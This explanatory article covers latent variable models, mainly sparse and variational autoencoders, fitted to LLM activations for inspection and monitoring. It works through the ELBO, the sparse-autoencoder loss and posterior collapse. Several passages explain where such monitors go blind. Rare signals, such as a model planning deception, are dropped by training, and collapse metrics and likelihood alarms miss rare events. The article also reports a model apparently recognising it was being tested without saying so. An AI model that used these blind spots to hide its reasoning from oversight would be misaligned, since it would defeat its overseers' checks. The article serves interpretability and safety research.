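# Latent variable models for inspecting and monitoring trained AI systems, and how they fail

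## What is a latent variable model, and how is one applied to a trained AI system?

A latent variable model is a statistical model that explains data using quantities nobody has measured. Psychologists were among the first to build them. Pupils who do well in Latin tend to do well in arithmetic too, and a psychologist can explain this by supposing that a general ability influences both marks. This ability is the latent variable, or latent for short, and the psychologist has to infer it from the marks.

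Researchers now fit such models to trained AI systems, mostly large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots. The studied model is the trained AI system that someone wants to understand or monitor. The latent variable model is a separate model, and fitting it does not change the studied model.

When an LLM processes text, each of its layers produces a vector, or list of numbers, for every token (a word or part of a word). This vector is called the layer's activation for that token. At the middle layer of Llama 8B, an open model from Meta, it has 4,096 entries. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected a billion such vectors to train their models in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. The AI company Anthropic notes in *Decomposing language models into understandable components* that researchers can record every neuron (a single entry in the vector) at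 once, silence or stimulate individual neurons, and test the network on any input. But a single neuron has no consistent meaning. In one small language model, the same neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

One possible cause is superposition, discussed in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). A network may represent more features of its data than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If so, the features are present in the vector, but no single entry shows them, so researchers have to infer them.

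### Two numbers and one hidden cause

Take a toy activation with just two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and suppose that one hidden cause z drives both. Say that z is how formal the text is. The model needs an assumption about z before anyone looks at the activation. This is the prior, here a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It also needs a rule for how z produces activations:

x₁ = 2z + noise, x₂ = z + noise,

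where each noise term is normal with variance 1. The rule fixes p(x | z), the probability of an activation given the latent, which statisticians call the likelihood. The part of the model that maps latents back to data is the decoder.

Now an activation arrives: (2, 2). What was z? Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, the distribution of the latent once the data point is known:

p(z | x) = p(x | z) p(z) / p(x).

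The posterior for this model has an exact formula. It is normal, with mean (2x₁ + x₂)/6 and variance 1/6. For (2, 2), the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.41, so the text is probably on the formal side. Decoding z = 1 gives the reconstruction (2, 1). The observed x₂ is 1 higher than its reconstructed value, and the model treats that difference as noise.

The KL divergence from the posterior to the prior measures how much the activation revealed about z. In general, the KL divergence measures how far a distribution q is from another distribution p. It is the average of ln(q/p) over values drawn from q, measured in nats, and is zero when the two distributions are equal. In this case, the divergence from the posterior to the prior is 0.98 nats. Swapping the two distributions gives 4.6 nats, so the order matters. If a latent's posterior equals its prior for every activation, the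 latent carries no information about the activation, a failure called posterior collapse.

The example is unusually easy because the denominator p(x) has a formula when there is one latent and a straight-line decoder. p(x) is the probability of the activation, calculated by integrating over all values of z. When people refer to the likelihood of a data point without mentioning a latent, they mean this quantity. If the decoder is a neural network, there is generally no formula, and approximating the integral on a grid quickly becomes infeasible as the number of latents grows. Even ten values for each of 100 latents would require 10¹⁰⁰ points.

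The traditional way to approximate the posterior, described in *Amortized Variational Inference* (Ganguly, Jain and Watchareeruetai, 2022), is to choose a simple family of distributions and search, for each data point, for the member closest to the true posterior in KL divergence. An encoder replaces these separate searches with one function that maps any activation to an estimated posterior, typically a mean and a standard deviation for each latent. In the toy model, the encoder gives a mean of (2x₁ + x₂)/6 and a variance of 1/6, which are exact. A trained encoder is an approximation, and the amortisation gap is the quality lost by using it instead of the best member of the family for each input.

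### Where the two main families came from

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, showed how to train an encoder and a decoder together by ordinary gradient methods, even when the posterior has no formula. They called the result a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is any network that learns to reproduce its input through an intermediate code. The training objective, the evidence lower bound, rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises encoder outputs that stray from the prior. On images of handwritten digits and faces, the method converged faster than the older wake-sleep algorithm and reached a better value of the objective in every comparison. The toy model above belongs to the same family and is related to principal component analysis, a much older, standard way of finding the directions in which data vary most. Kingma and Welling cite a 1998 proof that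 a linear model of this kind becomes principal component analysis as the noise shrinks to zero.

The sparse autoencoder began in the study of vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to small edges at particular angles. They described each image patch as a sum of basic patterns, each multiplied by a coefficient, and added a penalty that favoured using few coefficients at once. From patches of 16 by 16 pixels, cut from ten landscape photographs, their program learned 192 patterns, most of them small, oriented and edge-like, much as in the cortex. The coefficients are latent variables in the full sense because, as Olshausen and Field point out, the penalty can be read as the negative logarithm of a prior under which each coefficient is usually close to zero.

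Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), took up the case that matters most for language models, where there are more patterns than the data have dimensions. Suppose the toy activation is (2, 2) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). Two latents of size 2 on the first two directions reproduce the activation perfectly, but so does a single latent of size 2.83 on the diagonal, so reconstruction alone cannot determine which is right. A penalty on the sum of the latents favors the diagonal, because its sum is 2.83 rather than 4. The set of available directions is called a dictionary, and everything a researcher later infers from it depends on this preference for few active latents being correct.

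Olshausen and Field's program solved a small optimisation problem for every image. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) describes replacing this method with a sparse autoencoder as trading precision for speed. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset and sets negative results to zero, all in one pass. The decoder then adds up the dictionary directions, each scaled by the corresponding result.

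In 2023 two groups applied this method to language models at about the same time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) built on earlier dictionary learning by Yun and colleagues and by Sharkey and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, took a one-layer language model and trained sparse autoencoders on eight billion activations of a layer with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 directions. Researchers soon trained sparse autoencoders on larger models. O'Neill and colleagues list one with 16 million latents for GPT-4, another for Claude 3 Sonnet, and a public set covering every layer of Gemma 2. The method is still developing, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a June collection of preliminary results, includes a new variant that works with averages over a turn of conversation.

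A variational autoencoder's encoder outputs a distribution for each latent, while a sparse autoencoder's outputs a single number with no measure of uncertainty. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) combined the two approaches and tested the hybrid on Pythia-70M, a small research model. The hybrid was better at separating spurious concepts from relevant ones, but it preserved the language model's performance less well and left far more latents dead (never or almost never active).

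### What the model is fitted to

Most commonly, the latent variable model is fitted to the studied model's activations, as described so far. Models other than sparse autoencoders can also be used. Luo and colleagues fitted a diffusion model, a network that learns the distribution of activations by learning to remove noise from them. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder whose latent is a passage of English text. One language model turns the activation into a description, and another turns the description back into an activation.

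Researchers can also fit a latent variable model to the studied model's inputs or outputs. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from sparse autoencoders trained on news headlines and on speeches in the US Congress, with latents for protest, for the national debt and for people called Katie or Kathryn. The autoencoder needs each text as a vector, which usually comes from a language model, but the object of study is the text. The same technique could sort a chatbot's prompts or replies into recurring themes. It cannot detect a computation that leaves no trace in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to represent that it was being tested without saying so in its output, and a latent variable model fitted only to transcripts would have had little evidence of this.

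In the remaining arrangement, the studied model contains latents of its own. Some agents, such as programs that play games or control robots, have a learned world model, a network that compresses each observation into a few latents and predicts how those latents will change after each possible action, so that the agent can compare plans before acting. A researcher does not have to fit a second model to obtain these latents, and there is less doubt that they matter, since the agent uses them to plan. But because training shaped them to predict observations, they may be as hard to interpret as any activation, in which case the researcher still has to fit a second model to them.

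### Inspection and monitoring

A person who inspects a studied model reads the latents as a description of what is happening inside it. For example, when Anthropic checked Claude Opus 4.6 before release, an early version sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The text descriptions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues obtained suggested that the model had fixed on Russian as the user's first language. The researchers followed this lead to the training data and confirmed it when they found prompts that had been translated into English alongside replies left in the original language.

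Interpreting a sparse autoencoder takes an extra step because each latent is a number with no label. According to *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), researchers either collect the inputs that activate the latent most strongly or intervene along its decoder direction and see what changes.

Bricken and colleagues state three conditions that latents must meet for such a reading to be useful. People must be able to describe when a latent is active, and the description must hold on varied inputs, including ones designed to break it. Changing the latent must affect later layers in a way that fits the description. Together, the latents must also account for much of what the layer does. Beyond these three conditions, training the latent variable model a second time should produce much the same latents, since otherwise the description reflects the training run as much as the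 network. The most ambitious hope for inspection is "enumerative safety", which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes as a complete list of a model's features that would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. An incomplete list could still be very useful, but it would not provide that guarantee.

Monitoring is a different job. Here software computes a score for each input while the studied model is in service, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. The score can come from a particular latent, from the reconstruction error, or from the likelihood p(x). The toy model shows that these are different signals:

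| Activation | Posterior mean of z | Squared reconstruction error | Log-likelihood (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | −3.7 |
| (8, 4) | 3.3 | 2.2 | −9.4 |
| (−2, 4) | 0.0 | 20.0 | −12.7 |

An alarm on the latent would catch (8, 4), an extremely formal text, but miss (−2, 4), because its two numbers cancel out and make z exactly average. An alarm on reconstruction error would catch (−2, 4) but miss (8, 4), and an alarm on likelihood would catch both. However, (8, 4) might be a harmless legal contract, and a harmful request could be at (2, 2), where all three scores are ordinary.

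A monitor needs a score that separates the cases that matter from the rest, keeps doing so on inputs unlike its training data, and takes little enough compute to run on every message. False alarms must also be rare, because a 1% rate on a service with a million harmless messages a day means 10,000 false alarms daily. The latents don't have to be readable by people. A good inspection tool may be unsuitable for monitoring simply because it takes too much compute. For example, the natural language autoencoder needs a language model built on the same architecture as the studied one to write a whole passage about a single activation, which is reasonable in an audit but takes a lot of compute on live traffic.

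Peng and colleagues make a related distinction between acting on known concepts and discovering new ones. They think sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovery. If a concept is already named and has labelled examples, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier, directly on the activations, and a reconstruction contains no information that the original activation lacked. This is a reason against using sparse autoencoders as alarms for known dangers. It doesn't apply to all monitoring, because an alarm on reconstruction error or likelihood is meant to catch dangers that nobody thought to label, so there are no examples on which to train a probe.

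## What are these models trained to do, and what does that training reward?

The natural aim for a latent variable model is to make the activations in its training data as probable as possible, which means raising the average of ln p(x). With a neural decoder nobody can calculate p(x), so training raises a substitute that never exceeds ln p(x) and that a few random draws are enough to estimate. Statisticians also call p(x) the evidence, hence the substitute's name, the evidence lower bound or ELBO. Variational autoencoders use it directly. Sparse autoencoders minimise a simpler loss, which comes from the same kind of model with one term left out. (Diffusion models of activations, which learn by flow matching, and natural language autoencoders, which learn to rebuild an activation by way of text, come later.)

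### Deriving the bound

Bayes' theorem, rearranged, gives p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x) for any value of z, where p(x, z) = p(x | z) p(z) is the joint probability of the activation and the latent. Write q(z | x) for the distribution that the encoder outputs. Multiplying and dividing by q and taking logarithms gives

ln p(x) = ln [p(x, z) / q(z | x)] + ln [q(z | x) / p(z | x)].

The left side doesn't contain z, so averaging both sides over values of z drawn from q leaves it unchanged. On the right, the average of the last logarithm is the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. With E_q standing for the average,

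ln p(x) = E_q[ln p(x, z) − ln q(z | x)] + KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x)).

The log-likelihood ln p(x) equals the E_q term plus the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to the true posterior. A KL divergence is never negative, so the E_q term, called the ELBO, is a lower bound on ln p(x). Ganguly and colleagues also derive the bound from Jensen's inequality, the rule that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This derivation is shorter but doesn't show how far the ELBO is below ln p(x). Some papers, such as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), minimise the negative of the ELBO and call it the variational free energy.

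Splitting p(x, z) into its two factors gives the form that researchers use in training:

ELBO = E_q[ln p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The objective no longer contains the true posterior, which nobody can compute. It has a reconstruction term and a KL penalty for moving away from the prior. If the decoder's noise is normal with variance σ², the reconstruction term is the average of −‖x − x̂‖²/(2σ²), where x̂ is the decoder's output, plus a constant. Increasing the average squared error by 2σ² therefore lowers the objective as much as adding one nat of KL divergence.

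Changing the encoder does not change ln p(x), so any increase in the bound comes from an equal decrease in the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. Changing the decoder can raise the bound either by making the data more probable or by making the true posterior easier for the encoder to match. Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015) point out in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* that training therefore favours models with simple posteriors. That can be convenient, but it also means that the latents partly reflect what the encoder was able to express.

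### A worked example

In a simple example that can be solved exactly, one latent has prior N(0, 1), where the two numbers are the mean and the variance. The observation is the latent plus noise of variance 1, and its value is 2. Before its value is known, the observation has distribution N(0, 2), so ln p(2) = −2.27. Given the value 2, the latent has posterior N(1, 1/2).

Suppose that the encoder outputs N(m, s²). The reconstruction term is then −0.92 − ½[(2 − m)² + s²], and the KL divergence to the prior is ½(m² + s² − 1 − ln s²). Four possible outputs score as follows, in nats:

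| Encoder output | Reconstruction term | KL to prior | Bound | Gap to −2.27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), the prior | −3.42 | 0 | −3.42 | 1.15 |
| N(2, 0.1) | −0.97 | 2.70 | −3.67 | 1.40 |
| N(1, 1) | −1.92 | 0.50 | −2.42 | 0.15 |
| N(1, 1/2), the posterior | −1.67 | 0.60 | −2.27 | 0 |

The gap in the last column equals the KL divergence from the encoder's output to the true posterior, as the identity requires. An encoder that outputs the prior for every observation has a gap of 1.15 nats. N(2, 0.1) reconstructs the observation best but has the worst bound, because it centers the latent variable on the full observed value of 2 when half of that value is probably noise.

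### Gradients through a random draw

Training the encoder requires estimating the rate at which the reconstruction term changes with m and s. This is hard because the term is an average over random draws of z, whose distribution depends on m and s. The naive estimate for m multiplies ln p(x | z) for each draw by the rate at which ln q(z | x) changes with m. This estimate is correct on average, but Kingma and Welling found it too noisy to be practical.

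Their solution is the reparameterisation trick. Instead of drawing z directly, the program draws a number ε from N(0, 1) and sets

z = m + sε.

The distribution of z is the same as before, but the randomness now comes from ε, which does not depend on the encoder. For a given ε, z is a differentiable function of m and s, so backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, can trace the effect of each through the decoder.

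In the example, when the encoder starts at N(0, 1), the true gradient of the reconstruction term with respect to m is 2. Single-draw estimates from both methods have mean 2, but the naive estimate has variance 29 and the reparameterised estimate, 2 − z, has variance 1. Because the gradient is positive, training raises m. As m rises, the KL term contributes an opposing gradient of −m, and the two gradients balance at m = 1, the mean of the true posterior.

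In each training step, the encoder maps a batch of activations to means and standard deviations, the program draws one ε per latent, the decoder reconstructs the activations, and gradient ascent on the bound adjusts both networks. Kingma and Welling found that one draw per data point was enough with batches of 100. In the Gaussian case, the formula above gives the KL term exactly, so that term adds no noise.

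### Variants of the bound

The simplest change puts a weight β on the KL term:

E_q[ln p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

In the worked example, the best encoder output becomes N(2/(1 + β), β/(1 + β)). At β = 4 this is N(0.4, 0.8), and the KL divergence to the prior falls from 0.60 nats to 0.09, so the latent carries much less information about the observation. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) notes that the objective is still a lower bound on the log-likelihood when β is at least 1. When β is below 1, the objective can exceed the log-likelihood. At β = 0.1, its best achievable value in the example is −1.22, above the true log-likelihood of −2.27.

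Researchers usually raise β hoping to get one latent for each thing that varies in the data. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues trained models on images of a blob that differed only in its horizontal and vertical position. With β = 1 the model spread the two positions over four latents, and with β = 150 it used two. Raising β also worsens reconstruction. *Disentangling by Factorising* explains why by splitting the KL term, averaged over the data, into the mutual information between data and latents and the divergence of the latents' overall distribution from the prior. A large β penalises both, so the latents carry less information about the data, though only the divergence has to do with keeping them independent.

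β can also be read as a change of prior. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) shows that the weighted objective is equivalent to an ordinary bound whose prior is proportional to p(z) raised to the power β, plus some correction terms. For a standard normal prior, this reduces the variance to 1/β. In the example at β = 4, the narrower prior alone would give a posterior of N(0.4, 0.2). Its mean matches the one found above, but the actual variance is 0.8 rather than 0.2 because a correction term rewards the encoder for spread-out outputs.

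Burda and colleagues changed something else, the severity with which the bound treats bad guesses. Because the ordinary bound averages logarithms, a few draws of z that explain the activation very badly can ruin the score, even if others explain it well. The importance-weighted bound takes k draws and averages before taking the logarithm:

L_k = E[ ln (1/k) Σᵢ p(x, zᵢ) / q(zᵢ | x) ].

With k = 1 this is the ELBO. Burda and colleagues proved that the bound never gets looser as k grows, and that it approaches ln p(x) if the ratios inside the sum are bounded. If the encoder in the worked example just repeats the prior, raising k from 1 to 2 lifts the bound from −3.42 to about −2.76. They argue that an encoder may be good enough even if it puts only a fifth of its draws in the right region, which leaves the decoder free to learn more complicated posteriors. In their experiments, training on this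 bound gave richer latents and better likelihoods on held-out data, with compute growing in proportion to k.

*Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) showed that L_k is the ordinary bound for a more complex distribution than the one the encoder outputs. The encoder proposes candidates, and the importance weights adjust them to form that more complex distribution. This matters for inspection because the encoder's mean and standard deviation describe only the proposal, not the model's inferred distribution over a latent. *A Review of Learning with Deep Generative Models from Perspective of Graphical Modeling* (2018) also describes a training problem: more draws tighten the bound but make the encoder's gradients noisier relative to their size.

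Discrete codes remove the KL term's influence on training. In vector quantisation, the method of *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), the encoder outputs a vector, the model replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned codebook, and the decoder works from that entry. Picking the nearest entry has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient at the decoder's input to the encoder's output. Two further loss terms move the codebook entries towards the encoder's outputs and stop those outputs from drifting away. *Generative Models* (2026) shows that the KL divergence is ln Q for a codebook of Q entries, because the encoder puts all its probability on one code and the prior is uniform. This value is the same for every input (6.24 nats with 512 codes), so it doesn't affect training.

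Designers can also choose the prior. Vafaii and colleagues use latents that are either on or off, each with its own prior probability of being on. The lower that probability, the larger the KL penalty for turning the latent on. If a latent has prior probability 1 in 1,000 and the encoder is certain that it is on, the penalty is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, and turning it on has to improve the reconstruction by more than that to reduce the loss.

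Most models also assume that neighbouring activations are independent, because the penalty applies to each one separately. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) object that this is false for images, where an object covers many adjacent patches. They split each latent into a smooth part that neighbours share and a local part for edges and small objects. On synthetic data with known concepts, their version recovered the concepts better than standard sparse autoencoders in 288 of 300 settings, but it reconstructed fine spatial detail less well. They cite a similar objection for language models, where token order also matters.

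### The sparse autoencoder's loss

A sparse autoencoder looks like a different sort of object, with no distributions in it. But its usual loss follows from the same ingredients in a few lines. Let the activation be x = Dz + noise, where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and the noise is normal with variance σ² in every entry. Give each latent a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially:

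p(zⱼ) = (1/2b) exp(−|zⱼ|/b).

The scale b is the average size of a latent. Taking minus the logarithm of the joint probability gives

−ln p(x, z) = ‖x − Dz‖²/(2σ²) + Σⱼ|zⱼ|/b + constant.

Now look for the single most probable z instead of a distribution over z. Multiplying through by 2σ² doesn't move the minimum, and leaves

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ|, with λ = 2σ²/b.

*Latent Terms* (2026) gives the general loss for sparse autoencoders as squared error plus λ times the sum of the latents' absolute values (the L1 penalty). For a fixed decoder, minimizing this loss finds the most probable latents if the noise is Gaussian and the latents have a Laplace prior. λ is then twice the noise variance divided by the Laplace scale, which is the typical size of the latents. For example, a noise variance of 0.5 and a scale of 0.25 give λ = 4. If the encoder only outputs positive numbers, the prior is the positive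 half of the Laplace distribution and λ is the same. A researcher who raises λ to get a sparser dictionary is in effect assuming noisier activations or smaller latents, even if nobody has measured either.

Mencattini and colleagues describe the whole procedure as amortised maximum a posteriori inference, which means that an encoder predicts the peak of the posterior.

With one latent on one direction of length 1, the best value for the latent is the observation minus λ/2, or zero if the result would be negative. In the worked example with σ² = 1 and b = 1, λ is 2, so an observation of 2 gives a latent of 1, and an observation of 0.8 gives exactly 0. The exact zeros come from taking the peak of the posterior, since the posterior mean at 0.8 would not be exactly 0. The subtraction also makes every active latent too small by λ/2, even when there is no noise.

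To see what is missing, write the bound as

ELBO = E_q[ln p(x, z)] + entropy of q(z | x).

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and for a normal distribution with standard deviation s it is ln s + 1.42. As s approaches zero, the distribution shrinks to a single point, and both the entropy and the bound go to minus infinity. The sparse autoencoder drops the entropy and keeps ln p(x, z) at that point. This equals ln p(x) + ln p(z | x), so it exceeds ln p(x) whenever the posterior density at the point is above 1, which happens easily when the noise is small. If the noise variance in the worked example is 0.01 instead of 1, the log-likelihood is −2.90 but the point estimate is −1.52. The loss therefore doesn't bound any quantity a monitor would want to know, and a low loss on an activation does not by itself mean that the activation is probable.

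The missing entropy term also affects training. Doubling every dictionary direction and halving every latent leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the L1 penalty, so without some restriction the penalty can shrink to almost nothing. In the full bound, the entropy term prevents this because shrinking the latents narrows their distributions, and the entropy penalty grows each time. Sparse autoencoders need a separate restriction, so O'Neill and colleagues fix the length of every dictionary direction at 1. Baker and Li's hybrid restores the uncertainty by sampling latents with the reparameterisation trick and adding a β-weighted KL term.

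Many recent sparse autoencoders have no L1 penalty. In the TopK form, which Peng and colleagues set beside the L1 form, the encoder computes all its latents, keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero, and training minimises

‖x − D TopK(encoder(x))‖².

The limit on active latents is now enforced exactly instead of through a penalty, and the activations of the latents that remain active are not shrunk. The corresponding prior treats every set of at most K active latents as equally acceptable and all other sets as impossible. This is a cruder assumption than the Laplace prior, but K is much easier to choose than λ.

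### What earns nothing

None of these formulas has a term for whether a person can understand a latent. Suppose a model has two latents under a standard normal prior, one for formality and one for topic. Replacing them with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, and adjusting the decoder to match leaves the prior and p(x) unchanged for every activation, but both latents become hard to read because each mixes formality with topic. Melis, György and Blunsom (2020) make the general point in *Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* that models with equally good likelihoods can have very different posteriors. The bound can still be higher for one such model than another if the encoder has to treat its latents as independent. Burgess and colleagues think this is why a large β often gives readable latents, but on their account a large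 β favours latents that contribute different amounts to reconstruction, and these only sometimes match human concepts.

Sparsity is another way to choose among models that reconstruct equally well, and a more promising one, because a latent that is rarely active is often easier to describe. But sparsity doesn't guarantee interpretable latents. Mencattini and colleagues report that, for a fixed number of active latents, the dictionary with the best reconstruction can be one whose directions each mix unrelated meanings. Vafaii and colleagues warn that good reconstruction doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has learned useful features, and instead test theirs on how well it can find and change known concepts.

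The loss doesn't reward accurately describing the studied model's computation either. The squared error contains x and x̂ but no weights from later layers, so two errors of the same length add the same amount to the loss, even if one changes the studied model's next word and the other has no effect. The loss also doesn't depend on how the network produced the activation. In the earlier example of the activation (2, 2), the L1 penalty favoured one latent on the diagonal over one on each axis. It would do this even if the network had written two separate features, one on each axis, and later layers read them separately.

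A sparse autoencoder can lose more of a computation that is spread over many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simplified activation with one stable direction plus random variation across many others. Suppose the stable part has size 2, and the variation has the same average squared length but is spread over 100 directions at right angles to it and to each other. Each of those directions then has a typical size of 0.2. With λ = 2 the threshold is 1, so the autoencoder sets nearly all of them to zero. The latents represent little besides the stable part, shrunk from 2 to 1, and about five-eighths of the activation's average squared length is in the error.

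Rare signals are at a disadvantage for a reason that is visible in the L1 loss. Suppose a feature has size a, appears in a fraction ρ of activations, and no other latent covers it. Without a latent of its own it adds a² to the loss each time it appears. With one it adds λa − λ²/4. The average saving from including it in the dictionary is therefore

ρ (a − λ/2)².

With λ = 2, representing a strong signal of size 5 that appears once in a million activations lowers the average loss by 0.000016. Representing a formatting habit of size 1.5 that appears in a tenth of activations lowers it by 0.025, roughly 1,600 times as much. If there is room for only one of them, training keeps the formatting habit, even if the rare signal is the studied model planning to deceive its user. TopK removes the penalty λ, but a signal's frequency ρ still affects how much it counts. The ELBO is also an average over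 the data, and Burgess and colleagues saw a similar effect when they trained a model on simple shapes and slowly raised the number of nats it could use. At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only the shape's position. It added size at 7.3 nats, the type of shape at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. Position came first because misplacing a shape by a few pixels sharply lowers the likelihood, not because position is the most important thing about an image.

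Rare features take longer to learn, even when the dictionary has room for every feature. Vafaii and colleagues show that the gradient for an isolated feature's direction is proportional to how often the feature is active. If the frequencies of 16,384 features fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, plain gradient descent takes at least 16,384 times as long to correct the slowest direction as the fastest. With Adam, the optimiser used to train many sparse autoencoders, the ratio is still at least 128 in their idealised analysis. Their method divides the frequency out of the gradient, and on synthetic data it detected the rarest quarter of features better than the standard sparse autoencoders they compared it with. This rescaling changes only the speed of learning, not the minimum of the loss, so a dictionary that is too small for all the features still minimises the loss by leaving out the rare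 ones.

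## Why do some latents stop carrying information?

A sparse autoencoder may leave out a rare signal because its dictionary has no room for it. A variational autoencoder can leave one out even when it has spare latents, because of posterior collapse. A collapsed latent's posterior matches the prior for every activation, so an alarm based on that latent either always sounds or never does.

Collapse can affect only some latents, and it can also be partial. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (He, Spokoyny and colleagues, 2019) describes two partial states that occur during training. In model collapse, the true posterior equals the prior, so the decoder ignores the latent. In inference collapse, the decoder uses the latent, but the encoder still outputs the prior for every input. A slower search for the posterior, one input at a time, could recover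 the information that the encoder misses in inference collapse, but in model collapse the latent has no information to recover.

### Measuring collapse

Researchers usually measure collapse by the KL divergence from the encoder's output to the prior, computed separately for each latent. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) define a latent as collapsed if this divergence is below ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs. They set δ to 1% and use an ε of 0.01 nats for their main counts.

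Those settings are risky for a monitor. A latent that stays at the prior on 99.5% of inputs and has a divergence of 5 nats on the other 0.5% has collapsed by this definition, yet an alarm for a rare danger should behave this way. Counting collapsed latents in a monitor therefore requires a δ well below the frequency of the event.

The average divergence can mislead in the other direction. An encoder that outputs N(1, 1) for every input has a divergence of 0.5 nats, although its output never changes. The mutual information between input and latent corrects for this:

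I = average of KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z) is the average of the encoder's outputs over all the data. In this example both terms are 0.5, so I is zero. He and colleagues estimate the second term by sampling and warn that the result is an estimate of an upper bound on I, so a latent may look more informative than it is.

Likelihood is a poor substitute for these measures. *λ-VAE* (Demisse, 2026) compared two image models with nearly equal likelihood scores, 3.518 and 3.494 bits per dimension, but the share of the decoder's capacity devoted to the latents differed between them by a factor of 6.2.

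### The linear case

Lucas and colleagues worked out collapse exactly for a model with a straight-line decoder, x = Wz + μ + noise, where the noise has variance σ² in every direction. In this model each principal direction of the data can be treated alone. Let v be the variance of the data along one of them. A latent with decoder weight w gives the model a variance of c = w² + σ² in that direction, and the average log-likelihood is

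−½ (ln c + v/c) + constant.

This is highest at c = v, but c cannot fall below σ² because the noise is always present. If v is above σ², the best weight satisfies w² = v − σ². If v is below σ², the best weight is zero and the latent collapses.

A latent that survives has a posterior variance of σ²/v, against a prior variance of 1. The information it carries is therefore ½ ln(v/σ²). For data with variances 5, 2 and 0.5 in three directions, the latents carry the following amounts, in nats:

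| Noise variance | Direction with variance 5 | Direction with variance 2 | Direction with variance 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.26 | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

Every entry in this table comes from the exact posterior, so the encoder introduces no error. Lucas and colleagues prove that, in the linear case, the ELBO has no local maxima that the likelihood lacks, although researchers had mostly blamed collapse on the ELBO's KL term. When the noise variance is set too high, the most likely model omits the weaker directions. They confirmed this on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. With the noise variance fixed at the best value for 50 latents, adding more principal directions raised the likelihood at first but lowered it past 200 latents.

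The model treats the variation it drops as noise, which also weakens other alarms. At a noise variance of 1, the model's standard deviation in the third direction is 1, while the true value is 0.71. A deviation of 2.1 in that direction is a one-in-370 event in the data but about one in 30 under the model, so an alarm based on likelihood would hardly react.

Rare signals disappear first. Suppose a signal of size 5 appears in one activation in 10,000, in a direction where activations are otherwise zero. It adds only 0.0025 to the variance in that direction. With a noise variance of 1, the linear model drops the signal even though each appearance is five times the noise's standard deviation, and adding latents does not help. A sparse autoencoder with an unused latent and the earlier λ of 2 would keep the signal, because doing so still slightly lowers its loss.

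The obvious remedy is to learn the noise variance along with the other parameters. Its best value is the average variance of the directions that have no latent. In the example with two latents, this is 0.5, and neither latent collapses. But Lucas and colleagues report that many public implementations fix the noise variance at 1. They also tested deep networks with 200 latents on the digits, fixing the noise variance at different values. The share of latents that collapsed was 90% at a variance of 10, 27% at 1, 3% at 0.1 and zero at 0.01.

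Keeping more latents did not give a better model. After Lucas and colleagues retuned the noise variance for each trained network, the one trained at variance 1 had a better bound (−1,018) than the one trained at 0.1 (−1,191). Learning the variance during training gave the best bound, −1,011, with 48% of the latents collapsed. The share that collapsed also depended on the variance's starting value, and was 74% when it started at 10 and 27% when it started at 0.001. The linear theory doesn't predict this sensitivity. On photographs of faces, even the link between noise and collapse was irregular, with 3% of latents collapsed at a fixed variance of 1 and 33% at 0.1.

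### Other causes, and what their remedies cost

Researchers suspected early on that the decoder was a cause. On this point, He and colleagues cite 2016 work by Bowman and colleagues on text models whose decoder was an LSTM, a network that predicts each word from the words before it. Such a decoder can do well without the latent. The linear case shows why. Suppose the earlier words let the decoder predict 90% of the variance in the direction with variance 5. That leaves only 0.5 for the latent to explain, which is below the noise variance of 1, so the latent collapses.

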